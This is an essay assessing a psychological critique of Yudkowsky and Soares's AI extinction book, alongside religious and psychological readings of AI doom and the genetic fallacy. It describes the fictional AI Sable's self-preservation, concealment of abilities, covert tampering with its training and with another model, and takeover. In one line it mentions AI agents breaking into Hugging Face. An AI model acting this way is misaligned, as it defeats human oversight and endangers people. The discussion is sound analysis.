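In his last paragraph Watkins writes, "I can't tell you if AI will one day kill us all." Of the three claims his essay might support, this admission most weakens the debunking claim. Someone who doesn't know whether a belief is true can still argue that the believer has no good grounds for it, but he then has to examine those grounds, and Watkins barely does. He also doesn't argue that a bad motive would make good grounds worthless. The admission doesn't weaken the biographical claim, because fear of death could have led Yudkowsky to a true belief as easily as to a false one.

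Watkins could be right about the work's subject whether or not AI is dangerous, just as a poem about a storm can be about grief whether or not it rained. But a critic usually has to give some reason for looking past a text's apparent subject. If the extinction argument were obvious nonsense, it would be puzzling that a clever man had spent twenty years on it, and fear of death might explain why. Watkins declines to say that it is nonsense, so he doesn't rule out the more ordinary explanation that Yudkowsky writes about AI killing everyone because he has thought about AI and expects that to happen.

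To rule this out, Watkins would have to find something in the writing on AI that makes sense only if Yudkowsky means death, and his best candidate is the machine's determination to survive.

### Checking the essay against the texts

Watkins presents the will to survive as part of the machine's character. Yudkowsky and Soares derive it from instrumental convergence, because a machine with almost any goal will achieve less of it if it is switched off. *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't*, an essay on the website Human Progress, rejects this argument but describes it fairly, as requiring "no malice, no lust for power, no emotions at all", only reasoning about means and ends.

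When survival conflicts with a goal, someone who wants to survive out of fear behaves differently from something that values survival only as a means to that goal. A man terrified of death wants to live even if his life's work would go better without him. The paperclip-making AI that Watkins mentions would melt itself down if that would produce the most paperclips.

Sable is closer to the paperclip maker. AI in Context, which made a video version of the story, quotes the relevant passages in *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Sable tries to control what its next round of training will do to its thoughts, and it secretly rewrites a smaller model to be exactly what Sable wants. It also builds specialised versions of itself, "lobotomized so as to follow orders". Watkins could answer that Yudkowsky thinks a copy of a person is that person, so for him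 survival means preserving one's pattern of thought. That would explain why Sable protects its thoughts, but it would hardly explain why Sable builds lobotomized versions of itself.

The trait on which the likeness between man and machine depends has an explanation that doesn't involve the man's feelings. Overlooking it is Watkins's most damaging mistake. He could respond with the HAL essay's objection that the word "goal" leads us to imagine machines as animals. If so, Yudkowsky brought something human into his reasoning before he derived anything. But someone with no fear of death could make the same error, so it would be a reason to doubt the extinction argument, not a sign of what troubles Yudkowsky.

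Watkins also says that Sable "becomes conscious". In *Are you saying machines will become conscious?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that the book "doesn't discuss machine consciousness at all", where consciousness means subjective experience. They expect a superintelligence to be very good at modelling itself, but their best guess is that it would have no experiences. They compare this to a submarine, which moves through water without swimming as we do, and a robot arm, which works without blood. They add that their argument doesn't depend on this guess.

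The slip is understandable, because the story often describes what Sable knows and wants, and Yudkowsky and Soares call its first chapter "Realization". It weakens the likeness somewhat, since a machine without experiences can't dread anything. But it hardly affects the idea that Yudkowsky is writing about death, because a killer that feels nothing is, if anything, a better image of death than one with an inner life.

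Watkins also wrongly claims that Yudkowsky now rejects "the possibility that AI could ever be aligned". In *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons for expecting disaster, Yudkowsky wrote that "None of this is about anything being impossible in principle." He thought that if people had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, containing all the simple ideas that turn out to work, they could probably build an aligned superintelligence within months. He doubts that anyone will find those ideas in time without a chance to learn from failure.

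This error should matter to a critic of the book, because an unsolvable problem calls for a different policy from one that hasn't been solved yet. Correcting it barely weakens Watkins's reading and may even strengthen it. Transhumanists think of death as a hard technical problem that people have wrongly accepted as fate, and Yudkowsky thinks of alignment in much the same way.

Watkins makes a mistake about Yudkowsky's earlier proposal for airstrikes, but it doesn't affect his reading of Yudkowsky as a writer on death. He says that the book leaves out Yudkowsky's more alarming opinions, with "no talk of nuclear strikes on data centres this time", but Yudkowsky had not called for nuclear strikes before. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough*, he called for conventional airstrikes, though he did want nuclear powers to accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to stop large training runs. Soon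 afterwards he explained that he meant the risk of the other side retaliating, and that he still supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first.

Watkins remembered the article as being about nuclear war, and Vice had also presented it that way, under the headline "AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI". The headline exaggerates less than it might seem to, because Yudkowsky was willing to risk nuclear war.

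The book keeps the bombing proposal as part of its treaty, and Reason's review, *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, calls the plan "astoundingly casual authoritarianism". Soares also defended bombing as a last resort when he spoke to The Spectator. Watkins is therefore wrong that the authors hid their harshest idea to win over people who buy books at airports. The bombing proposal has no bearing on whether Yudkowsky is really writing about death.

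### How much of a god

According to the essay's subheading, Yudkowsky confuses an obsession with death with "a very modern fear of a techno-deity", meaning a machine with the powers of a god. About halfway through, Watkins compares superintelligence to Cthulhu, H. P. Lovecraft's monster, which is "unknowable, indescribable" and does nothing with humanity except wipe it out. By the end he describes the machine as a superhero. The two descriptions are consistent if Yudkowsky was trying to portray something like Cthulhu and failed, which seems to be what Watkins thinks.

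Sable is not like Cthulhu. In *Why did you have Sable’s expansion phase go that way?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say they deliberately made the story "especially slow and comprehensible". They could have had the company tell Sable to improve itself and then skipped to the end of the world. They expect the real thing to be much stranger.

One can check the comparison against God's traditional attributes in Judaism, Christianity and Islam. The details below come from the Sable story and three more pages of the supplement: *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, *Resources for Chapter 5* and *Resources for Chapter 6*.

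| Attribute of God | The AI in the book |
|---|---|
| Can do anything | Pushes technology close to the physical limits, boiling the oceans for coolant and mining stars for fuel, but can't break the laws of physics |
| Knows everything | Predicts events far better than people do, but tries things that fail |
| Has no maker | Comes out of a training run at a company called Galvanic |
| Needs nothing | Starts out on 200,000 chips that belong to someone else, and always needs matter and energy |
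| Is everywhere, always | Spreads through space over hundreds of millions of years and may run into aliens |
| Is perfectly good | Is unlikely to care about people "even a small amount" |
| Commands, judges and saves | Has no use for worship or obedience, and kills people as a side effect |

The machine comes closest to God in power, but it is not almighty, because at the start of the story it is weak enough to need to hide. Sable could prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859, but holds back because a proof would attract attention.

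A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum writes that Yudkowsky and Soares "say machines will be all-knowing and all-powerful" without presenting any evidence. This description of the book is inaccurate. His main complaint is that they never explain how programs that find correlations in data could come to have original ideas. One commenter replied that Yudkowsky and Soares are writing about what happens if somebody builds a superintelligence, and don't claim to know how to build one. Another answered that they want an urgent worldwide ban, so their argument does depend on superintelligence being likely fairly soon.

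The reviewer in Reason has a better objection to the machine's powers, arguing that the book assumes more intelligence brings "omnipotent control". But the only way to learn what some complex systems will do is to let them run. Markets and ecosystems may be like this, in which case a superintelligence trying to steer a civilisation would face much the same uncertainty as human planners do.

This is a good reason to doubt that any machine could run the world in detail, but a weaker reason to think we would be safe from one, because wrecking a civilisation takes much less foresight than governing it. Still, Sable has to stay hidden for a long time, and it needs people to keep the power stations running until it can replace them. A machine that kept misjudging how people would react might not get that far. The extinction claim therefore requires a machine much better than us at predicting and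 acting, but the machine doesn't have to be anywhere near almighty.

Watkins's comparison of the book's AI to a god only repeats what Yudkowsky and Soares already say if "god" means something far cleverer and stronger than people, and it is wrong if the word also means a creator who judges and saves. "Superhero" is closer, since superheroes are powerful without being almighty, but they usually care what happens to people, and the book's AI does not.

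The comparison fits the superintelligence that Yudkowsky hoped for when he was young much better. That machine would have been good and looked after people, and it might have let them live forever. The machine he now fears has the same power but none of the goodness. Watkins has good evidence that Yudkowsky once imagined a benevolent techno-deity that would abolish death, but his evidence doesn't support his claim that the later warnings were never about a machine.

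## Related readings of AI doom as religion, worldview or private dread

Scholars of religion were comparing intelligent machines to gods long before Watkins did. Robert Geraci's *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), which grew out of a 2008 article in the *Journal of the American Academy of Religion*, examined the popular books of the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Both men expected people to live on by copying their minds into machines. Geraci argued that they had inherited the structure of ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses, whose authors felt out of place in a corrupt world and looked forward to living in better bodies in the perfect world that would replace it.

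Farrell, in *The Singularity is Nigh!*, recalls that the French utopian Henri de Saint-Simon proposed a religion of progress two centuries ago, with Isaac Newton as its chief saint. But Saint-Simon, Moravec and Kurzweil were all hopeful. It is harder to explain why anyone would want to believe that a machine will kill everybody. Several critics have tried, and some explain the extinction claim by the fears or needs of the people who make it, which can be called a psychological reading.

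### The pattern of the apocalypse

Eschatology is religious teaching about the end of the world and what follows it. In *The AI Apocalypse*, an essay for the Social Science Research Council, Thelot (2026) describes six stages that most eschatological stories share. The world is corrupt, a prophet gives warning, a time of trials begins, humanity comes close to destruction, a higher power intervenes, and paradise follows. In Thelot's AI version, human bodies and minds are defective, and technology offers a way to escape them. People lose their jobs, a misaligned superintelligence threatens everyone, and researchers avert the threat by solving alignment. Humans then live forever as digital minds.

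Thelot also finds parallels with the Book of Revelation. A superintelligence that acts harmless until it has enough power resembles the Antichrist, who deceives people before he rules them, and the question of who will be able to afford digital immortality resembles the Last Judgment. Thelot concludes that policymakers needn't worry much about the warnings, and that they are more interesting for the "repressed ancient anxieties" behind them. Greg Epstein, who trained as a humanist chaplain, adds moral codes and threats of damnation to the religious parallels in *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*.

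To complete the pattern, Thelot has to combine the views of two groups, because the promise of paradise comes mainly from AI's optimists and the threat of extinction from its pessimists. Thelot writes that in both the Christian and the AI story the cataclysm is "not only inevitable but necessary" for paradise to arrive. Yudkowsky and Soares reject both claims. They think a treaty could prevent the cataclysm, and that if it came, no paradise would follow and no faithful remnant would be saved.

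A better fit wouldn't justify the conclusion about policy either. Thelot's example of a secular rescue is a team of scientists who work out at the last second how to divert an asteroid. A government would want to know whether an asteroid was really coming, and the story follows the same pattern either way.

The record of failed predictions is better evidence against AI doom than AI doom's resemblance to religion. Thelot cites a Wikipedia list of more than 200 dates on which someone expected the world to end. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) covers the technological predictions, including nuclear war, pollution and overpopulation, and remarks that "the demand for techno-apocalypses is much greater than the supply". People evidently predict the end of the world too often, which is a reason to start out sceptical of the next prediction. Readers should still judge each forecast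 on its own reasoning, as the article grants. The record could also never include an extinction forecast that came true, because nobody would be left to compile it.

### How bad news can reassure

Russell Johnson, who teaches religious studies at the University of Chicago, explains what people might get out of such forecasts in Religion News Service's *The grim satisfaction of AI doomsaying*. He writes that talk of the end times reassures some believers because they take it as evidence of God's power now, and they feel strong being on the side of someone capable of such destruction. Preachers also tend to say that some people will be spared if they repent. Johnson compares this to AI developers saying that we will survive if they align the machine, a condition he thinks persuades them to spend even more on building it.

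His evidence is mostly about how frightening stories affect their audiences. In a 1960s story by Arthur C. Clarke, the telephone network becomes conscious and humanity dies out. Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the World Wide Web, later credited the story as an inspiration. A recent Super Bowl advertisement for Amazon's Alexa+ showed the assistant killing the actor Chris Hemsworth in several ways, which Amazon evidently expected to help sales.

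Johnson's account fits the companies much better than it fits Yudkowsky, who doesn't side with the machine and wants nobody to build it. Yudkowsky's warnings may still have had the effect Johnson describes, since Sam Altman credits him with a part in the decision to start OpenAI. That effect wouldn't show that the warnings are false, because a true warning can tempt people just as easily.

Johnson doesn't examine the argument for extinction. He follows the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, who recommend in their book *The AI Con* that people ignore predictions of both utopia and apocalypse and focus on what AI already does to jobs, the environment and public information. Philip Ball made a similar argument in Prospect in autumn 2026, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, which presents extinction by AI as a story "imposed by the AI industry itself". That is wrong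 about Yudkowsky, who was already making the argument in 2008, when the AI industry barely existed.

### Becker on death and certainty

*More Everything Forever* (2025), by Adam Becker, a science journalist with a doctorate in astrophysics, comes closest to Watkins's theme. The book opens with Yudkowsky, whose hopes for humanity include immortality and, at the very least, "mansions with robotic servants for everyone" (Farrell, 2025, *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*). Becker calls the outlook of Yudkowsky and his peers an "ideology of technological salvation", in which technology will take care of everything else if we align the AI and avert the apocalypse. In Truthdig's *The Mad Religion of Technological Salvation*, he traces the version popular among technology billionaires to early and mid-twentieth-century science fiction and to Christian movements that expected technology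 to bring about the second coming.

The interviewer there summed up Becker's subject as a sales pitch driven by "the primordial fear of death". Becker was more specific in *Scientist Destroys Elon Musk's Mars Fantasy*, where he told Duran, "Death is the final loss of control." He called fear of death completely natural and said he shares it. But he thinks it goes beyond the normal level in tech billionaires, who want more control than anything could give them and don't see themselves as equal to other people. He added that anyone who thought he was irresponsibly psychoanalysing them from a distance should look up what Larry Ellison, the founder of Oracle, has said about dying.

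Becker was talking about tech billionaires who hope that technology will save them, so this doesn't explain why Yudkowsky expects it to kill him.

Becker has a different explanation for Yudkowsky, whom he considers a sincere "true believer". He told Riley, in *More Everything Forever, MORE MORE MORE!*, that people fear the unknown and find it comforting to think they have inside knowledge of the future, even if they believe the apocalypse is near. He said this also gives them a purpose. Becker doubts that Yudkowsky spends much time worrying that he is working on the wrong thing. He said the same was true of himself, because his own work helps him feel less lost in America's political crisis. People with a cause usually feel this way whether or not they are right, so the explanation is little help in judging whether Yudkowsky is.

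In "The Useful Idiots of AI Doomsaying", his Atlantic review of Yudkowsky and Soares, Becker adds that people who predict destruction by superintelligence "serve the same interests" as people who promise that it will solve everything. But his rejection of their ideas doesn't depend on motives, interests or religious overtones. He told Duran that the idea of the Singularity resembles a religion, but that the resemblance isn't what makes it false.

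He thinks it is wrong because intelligence isn't a single quantity that a machine could keep increasing. A brilliant string theorist wouldn't necessarily make a good longevity researcher. He also says that nobody has properly defined artificial general intelligence, and in April 2025 he told Hendrix, in *Adam Becker Takes Aim at Silicon Valley Nonsense*, that it wasn't coming in any meaningful way. The political scientist Dave Karpf, who discussed Yudkowsky and Soares's book with him in *Here Lies Humanity, Dead by Fancy Autocomplete*, says that Yudkowsky and Soares "can't define intelligence". They do define it, as prediction and steering, so a fairer complaint would be that these two words cover many skills that don't necessarily occur together.

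That complaint is a real objection to the idea of a rapid intelligence explosion. It is a weaker objection to the extinction claim, which requires a machine with enough of the relevant skills, whether they come from one ability or many. General-purpose models have also become much better at very different kinds of work since Becker gave these interviews, so it is now riskier to assume the skills will stay separate.

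Farrell, who admires Becker's book, suggests another reason not to infer too much from religious roots. The sociologist Max Weber argued that Calvinists' fear of damnation made them work and save, which helped create modern capitalism. Farrell wonders whether an irrational quest for eternal life similarly helped produce today's AI models, which work but which people might otherwise have thought too speculative to pay for.

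### Valentine's private dread

A more personal explanation came from within the rationalist community. In 2012 Valentine, as he calls himself on LessWrong, co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, which ran workshops on clear thinking. His profile on the forum says he realised in 2020 that he had been using fear of the end of the world "like an addictive drug". In June 2025 he set out a theory of that fear in *Consider chilling out in 2028*.

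His parents' generation had grown up with warnings that the air would be unbreathable by the 1970s, and they shrugged off every later scare. In his father's theory, which closely resembles Watkins's, people know they will die but can't bear to face it, so they suppress the fear, and it colours how they see the world. They find a plausible problem, turn it into the end of everything, and come to care more that it is world-ending than that anyone solves it.

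Valentine has come to doubt that it is all about mortality. He suggests instead that many very clever people carry pain from infancy, from before they had words or even a notion of other people. They can't recognise it as a memory because it has shaped what reality looks like to them. A distressed baby cries until somebody holds it. On this theory, the adult cries by describing how horrifying the world is. When friends agree, he feels a little as though someone has heard him, but nobody has held the baby, so the next description has to be worse.

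This would explain why the sense of doom lasts for decades and always seems to be growing. A friend of Valentine's compared it to a Shepard tone, a looping sound that seems to rise forever. It would also explain why the sense of doom is hard to discuss. Anyone who suggests that the dread has a private source appears to be belittling the danger. People reply that the danger is real, and Valentine agrees, but their dread goes unexamined.

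Valentine offers memories as evidence. In the 2010s, conversations at rationalist parties routinely drifted to subjects like infinite torture. At a retreat in about 2015, he was explaining to a facilitator that humanity was ignoring its real problems. The facilitator said he didn't follow all of it but that Valentine seemed upset, and offered him a hug. Valentine started crying. These memories are good evidence about Valentine, but he says he isn't sure the theory fits anyone else on the forum. The essay *Varieties of Doom* makes a similar observation about others, that people often respond to possible AI outcomes "with the force of the fear of death", although some of those outcomes are milder than death and some are worse.

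Valentine had preordered Yudkowsky and Soares's book, and he didn't ask anyone to stop worrying straight away. He proposed something like a stop-loss order, an investor's instruction to sell a share if its price falls too far. If the situation felt "basically like it does today" in January 2028, he thought the community should pause and consider whether emotional work was more urgent than AI strategy. He also wanted the community to find a future worth aiming for, because for years it had only had one to avoid.

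The first commenter to reply objected to the date. They said most people they knew with fairly short timelines thought 2032 to 2037 was the most likely period. Those people expected to be alive and well in 2028, so they would learn very little from a quiet 2028.

The test is also flawed because Valentine words it in two conflicting ways. In one place he asks whether 2028 will feel like 2025. It probably won't, because OpenAI's agents have since broken into Hugging Face. Elsewhere he asks whether people will have seen "more evidence of increasing direness than of actual manifest doom". By that wording, the break-in and every other alarming event that humanity survives count in favour of his theory. Valentine knew that his idea was hard to falsify, and he asked readers to help him work out how to distinguish a forecast distorted by trauma from one that failed because people had heeded it.

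### Samuel's two worldviews

In *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They’re selling a worldview*, written for Vox, Sigal Samuel offers an explanation that doesn't depend on anyone's fears. Yudkowsky and Soares's book persuaded her as she read it, but so did critics who regard AI as a normal technology, like electricity. She is trained in philosophy and can usually compare rival arguments, but she couldn't hold these two in mind at once. It reminded her of the drawing that looks like a duck one moment and a rabbit the next.

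Samuel took this as a sign that she was dealing with two worldviews. She describes a worldview as a combination of basic assumptions, ways of interpreting evidence and making predictions, and values. The parts support one another, so an outsider can easily miss a faulty one and find the whole story more plausible than it is. The authors' certainty also makes the story seem more plausible. Soares told her that the odds of death were above 95%. He objected to the word "risk", saying that people in a car heading for a cliff don't discuss "gravity risk".

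The headline goes further than the article, in which Samuel calls many of the book's arguments "alarmingly compelling". Her diagnosis also applies to both camps, so it gives no reason to prefer the calmer one. Many people hold views between the two, including the experts in the AI Impacts survey, whose median estimate was 5%.

Her advice to take the story apart is still useful, because one part is a value that many readers won't share. Yudkowsky told her that superintelligence would be desirable if people could align it, since it could help humanity settle elsewhere before the sun dies. He sees "literally nothing else our species can bet on" for colonising the galaxies.

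### Torres and the posthuman future

Émile Torres, a philosopher who studies ideas about human extinction, thinks this ambition explains everything. Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru coined the term TESCREAL for a family of overlapping movements: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Torres now describes TESCREAL as simply a name for the Silicon Valley worldview. Its central hope is that our technologically enhanced or digital successors, known as posthumans, will spread through the universe.

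In *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, published in Truthdig, Torres argues that Yudkowsky and Soares share this hope and object only to building superintelligence too soon. Torres distinguishes "terminal extinction", in which our species dies out, from "final extinction", in which it dies out without leaving posthuman successors, and reads Yudkowsky and Soares as objecting only to final extinction.

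The evidence is a series of quotations. MIRI wrote in a 2024 report that never building smarter-than-human systems "would be tragic". Yudkowsky told the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram that he didn't mind being replaced by a better organism but worried that "the organism won't be better". He told the interviewer Daniel Faggella that he would sacrifice all of humanity if that were the only reliable way to create godlike beings who cared about each other and had fun. In another conversation, he mused that one might "clear all the humans off the Earth" and leave it as a park.

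These quotations show that Yudkowsky wants a posthuman future and could accept the eventual passing of *Homo sapiens*. ARC's reviewer, who also rejects transhumanism, agrees that the authors want safe superintelligence in the end and play this down in the book. Torres goes further and says that they don't care whether our species goes extinct, but the quotations don't show that. Yudkowsky said that the sacrifice was not a choice we actually face. In the conversation about the park, he also saw a case for letting people now alive choose eternal youth without brain upgrades, which he would be unlikely to concede if he thought them disposable. He also explained his ambition to a reporter from Vox, so it isn't much of a secret.

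Torres (2026) returned to the subject that September in *AI Safety, Explained*, arguing that the posthuman goal is built into the word "alignment". The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002, and Torres takes it to cover anything that would prevent a posthuman utopia. If aligning a superintelligence means avoiding such a catastrophe, an aligned superintelligence has to deliver the utopia. This may well describe what the field's founders hoped for, but in the ordinary sense an aligned AI pursues what its makers intend, which could be much more modest.

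Torres's account is hard to reconcile with the reading about death. Watkins describes a man terrified of dying, while Torres describes one who would let everyone die, presumably including himself, for successors he would never meet. The remark about sacrificing humanity makes it hard to combine the two by treating a posthuman future as Yudkowsky's goal and fear of death as his motive, because everyone now alive would die before the posthumans could benefit them. The remark concerns an imaginary choice, so it is weak evidence of what he would do, but it counts against the idea that fear for his own life governs his thinking.

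The two critics also differ about the danger, which Watkins declines to judge. Torres trusts Yudkowsky even less than Watkins does, but agrees with him that an uncontrolled superintelligence would probably kill everyone. Torres thinks such a machine is a long way off and doubts that anyone could ever control one. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy compares the search for a permanent safeguard on software that keeps rewriting itself to the search for a perpetual motion machine, and Torres finds this convincing. Torres wants a permanent ban, while Yudkowsky and Soares would lift theirs once someone had solved alignment.

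| Critic | Interprets the warning as | Debunks it by its origin? | Disputes the technical case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geraci | Inherited apocalyptic religion (writing about the hopeful visions) | No | No |
| Thelot | Ancient apocalyptic anxiety | Yes | No |
| Johnson | End-times talk that makes AI look powerful | Partly | No |
| Becker | A faith in technology that offers certainty and purpose | No | Yes |
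| Valentine | Possibly, pain from infancy | Partly, with a review in 2028 | No |
| Samuel | One of two rival worldviews | Partly | Sets it against the rival view |
| Torres | A defence of the posthuman future | No | Only on whether control is possible |

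## The defence that the argument should be judged apart from the motive

Thelot tells policymakers not to worry much about AI doom because of where the idea comes from, and Watkins tells readers not to take Yudkowsky seriously. The obvious reply is that whether a superintelligence would kill everyone depends on facts about machines, which nobody can discover by studying Yudkowsky. Neither Yudkowsky nor his allies appear to have made this reply to Watkins directly. But they had been making it to similar critics for years, and some people who doubt the extinction claim have made it too.

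### Replies to readings of this kind

Kelsey Piper begins her review in The Argument by saying that discussing Yudkowsky as a person isn't worth anyone's time while companies are trying to build something that might kill us all. She grants that there is a lot to say about him, and admits that it is tempting to treat a book as an occasion for reflecting on its author or the cultural moment. She judges the book on its argument instead, and finds that it proves "a fair bit less than what it states". She also complains of having to reconstruct half the argument herself.

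David Shariatmadari, in the Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, is more willing to wonder about Yudkowsky's state of mind. He thinks Yudkowsky's near-certainty could come from "a kind of hysterical monomania" or from unusually thorough work on the problem. He doesn't try to decide which, because he thinks people should read the book either way.

Yudkowsky gave his own answer in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, an interview with John Horgan for Scientific American. Horgan had called the Singularity an "escapist, pseudoscientific" fantasy that distracts people from problems like war and climate change, and he asked Yudkowsky why that view was wrong. "Because you're trying to forecast empirical facts by psychoanalyzing people," Yudkowsky said. "This never works."

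He offered a question about software instead. Suppose an AI improves itself, and each improvement lets it find another k times as large. If k stays at 1.5, the tenth improvement after the first will be about 58 times as large as the first. If k stays at 0.5, all the later improvements combined will never exceed the first. So k determines whether the AI's improvement accelerates or dies out, and its value depends on what algorithms are like, whether or not the people who talk about it are escapists.

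Yudkowsky also told Horgan that he wasn't religious in any way. He thinks humanity should treat religion as a mistake, say "Oops" and get on with life. These statements are good evidence of what he believes, but they don't answer Geraci or Thelot, who argue that people can inherit the structure of a religious story without believing in the religion.

MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) answers a talk in which the web developer Maciej Cegłowski argued, among other things, that people who take superintelligence seriously are joining something like a religion. MIRI replies that many people have wrongly thought they could fly, but anyone who bet against the Wright brothers for that reason lost money. A sceptic in 1903 needed some physics to tell the Wrights from the others. MIRI accepts that an idea's crankish appearance is a reason to doubt it at first, but thinks this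 matters much less once you have heard the arguments.

Zack M. Davis, a member of the rationalist community, gave another reply in August 2025, when he wrote to Cade Metz, a New York Times reporter working on a book about the movement. Metz had been comparing belief in the Singularity to religion. Davis had made the same comparison in his diary at 17 but had come to think it was a mistake. He argued that if an intelligence explosion is a real event in our future, the right concepts for describing it won't particularly resemble "the fears and fantasies of humanity's past". He added that Ray Kurzweil's hopeful predictions look much more like a religion than Yudkowsky's work does, yet Yudkowsky's ideas caught on in a way that Kurzweil's didn't.

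The point about Kurzweil is a good reply to anybody who thinks religious appeal explains Yudkowsky's influence. The point about concepts can also help his critics. If accurate ideas about AI wouldn't look like old religious fears, then a close resemblance would suggest that somebody had borrowed the ideas from religion instead of working them out. Davis therefore needs the resemblance to be loose. It is fairly loose for the book's AI, which has little in common with God apart from great power.

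People on both sides agree that critics should stick to the argument, but they disagree about who has broken that rule. In September 2026 Scott Alexander accused Steven Pinker of saying, or helping others to say, that people fear AI only because they are male and that nobody should trust them because they live "unconventional lifestyles". Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, denied ever calling Alexander names. He agreed that attacking an idea is different from attacking a person, and still called most of the doom scenarios preposterous. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, responded to Pinker's arguments before moving on, as he had promised, to "directly impugning your honor". He answered Pinker's objection that intelligence is not a single quantity with the claim that each generation of AI has improved at translation, sonnets and political forecasting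 all at once.

### The genetic fallacy and Bulverism

The genetic fallacy (from "genesis") is the mistake of judging a claim by its origins and ignoring the reasons for it. According to doc.surf's *Genetic fallacy*, Mortimer Adler complained about it in a 1926 review of a popular history of philosophy, describing it as "the substitution of psychology for logic".

C. S. Lewis, whose lines about the atomic bomb appear at the end of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, named one version of this mistake "Bulverism" in the 1940s. It consists of assuming that an opponent is wrong and explaining how he came to be wrong, instead of refuting him. Lewis named it after a character he invented, Ezekiel Bulver. At the age of five, Bulver hears his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, and his mother answer, "Oh, you say that because you are a man." Bulver decides that he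 need never refute anybody again.

Lewis thought you had to show that a man is wrong before explaining why he is wrong. Suppose he does his accounts and concludes that he has a lot of money in the bank. You may suspect wishful thinking, but you can't find out whether he is right by examining his psychology. You have to do the sum yourself. If he got it wrong, you can then ask whether he made the mistake because he wanted to be rich.

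Watkins gives advice about Yudkowsky without first checking whether Yudkowsky's argument is correct. This comes close to Bulverism, the fallacy of explaining why someone is wrong before showing that they are. The objection doesn't apply to Watkins's interpretation, which is only a claim about what the work means.

Many philosophers would apply the same rule to the people who dismiss AI risk. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct the three arguments that they think critics use most often in the popular press. One is that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI does now. The other two concern human frailty and the chances people would have to intervene. None of the three is about the psychology of the people who worry. The philosophers say it hardly matters who made each argument, and they try to state each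 one as well as they can before looking for its faults. One of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about the dangers of AI. A reader could suspect bias because of that, but would still have to read the paper to find out whether it treats the critics fairly.

Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *The Genetic Fallacy* is more careful than what he told Horgan. His example of a good idea with a bad origin is the ring structure of benzene, which the chemist August Kekulé said he first saw in a dream. Chemists have since tested the idea so thoroughly that the dream doesn't matter. But Yudkowsky thinks people do need to consider where an idea came from when the evidence is less clear. He thinks they should distrust people with bad motives who "cannot present arguments independent of their own authority", but should consider any technical arguments first.

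Yudkowsky ends the essay with a rule that a critic could use against him. He writes that you should be extremely suspicious if you still believe the early suggestions of a source you later rejected. His younger self, whose first allegiance was to the Singularity, is one such source. Yudkowsky later decided that he had been badly wrong to expect a superintelligence to be good, but he kept his earlier beliefs that people can build one and that it would have the power to remake the world.

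In the same essay, Yudkowsky warns that you can't get to the truth just by reversing a foolish idea. A critic could say he did something like this when he replaced his belief in a machine that would save everyone with a belief in one that would kill everyone. He could reply that he has spent twenty years re-examining those beliefs, and that AI has become far more capable in that time, as he expected. This reply is fair on whether machines can keep getting cleverer, but less convincing on how much power the cleverest one would have, which nobody has been able to observe.

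### When the cause of a belief counts against it

Explaining where a belief came from can be a fair way to criticise it. The philosopher Richard Joyce imagined a pill that makes people believe Napoleon lost the battle of Waterloo. Someone who discovers they were once slipped the pill should stop relying on the belief until they have looked it up. The belief is true, but the pill would have produced it whatever had happened in 1815.

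Guy Kahane, another philosopher, calls a process like this "off track" in his 2011 account of debunking arguments, because it produces beliefs regardless of whether they are true. But if you had also read a history of the battle, you would have good grounds for the belief despite having taken the pill.

To use such an argument, Watkins would first have to show that fear of death led Yudkowsky to the extinction claim. His evidence is literary, and some evidence points the other way. When Horgan asked about immortality, Yudkowsky described his wish for a very long life as "an abstract want by induction". He wants to live one more day, and he expects to want the same tomorrow. This is much calmer than the "overwhelming fear" in Watkins's last sentence, although people don't always know what they are afraid of.

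A feeling can lead someone to investigate a question without deciding the answer, as grief did for the dam inspector. So although Yudkowsky would presumably fear death just as much if superintelligence were harmless, that doesn't show that his fear made his conclusion unreliable.

To debunk Yudkowsky's belief, a critic would have to show that fear decided his answer too. Yudkowsky's closest equivalent to the inspector's measurements is his reasoning about how training works and what almost any goal would lead a machine to do. If that reasoning is bad enough, fear might well be what keeps him from noticing, but a critic has to examine the reasoning to find out whether it is bad.

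There is still something to be said for discounting a frightened man's opinion before you have looked at his reasons. A wet lawn suggests that it has rained, but less strongly once you notice that somebody has left the sprinkler on, because the sprinkler already explains the wet grass. In the same way, a clever man's alarm suggests that he has found good evidence for it, but less strongly once you know that he was likely to be alarmed anyway. Once you have examined the evidence yourself, his fear makes no difference, just as the sprinkler makes no difference if you have watched it rain.

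### How much a frightened witness is worth

Some invented numbers make it easier to see how much the critic can gain. Suppose a reader gives extinction by AI a 10% chance before she has heard from Yudkowsky. She thinks that he would warn people with probability 0.6 if it were coming and 0.2 if it weren't. Imagine 1,000 worlds like ours as far as she can tell. Extinction is coming in 100 of them, and he gives a warning in 60 of those. It isn't coming in the other 900, and he gives a warning in 180 of those. She hears a warning in 240 worlds altogether, and it is correct in 60 of them, so the chance of extinction goes up to 25%:

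0.1 × 0.6 / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.25

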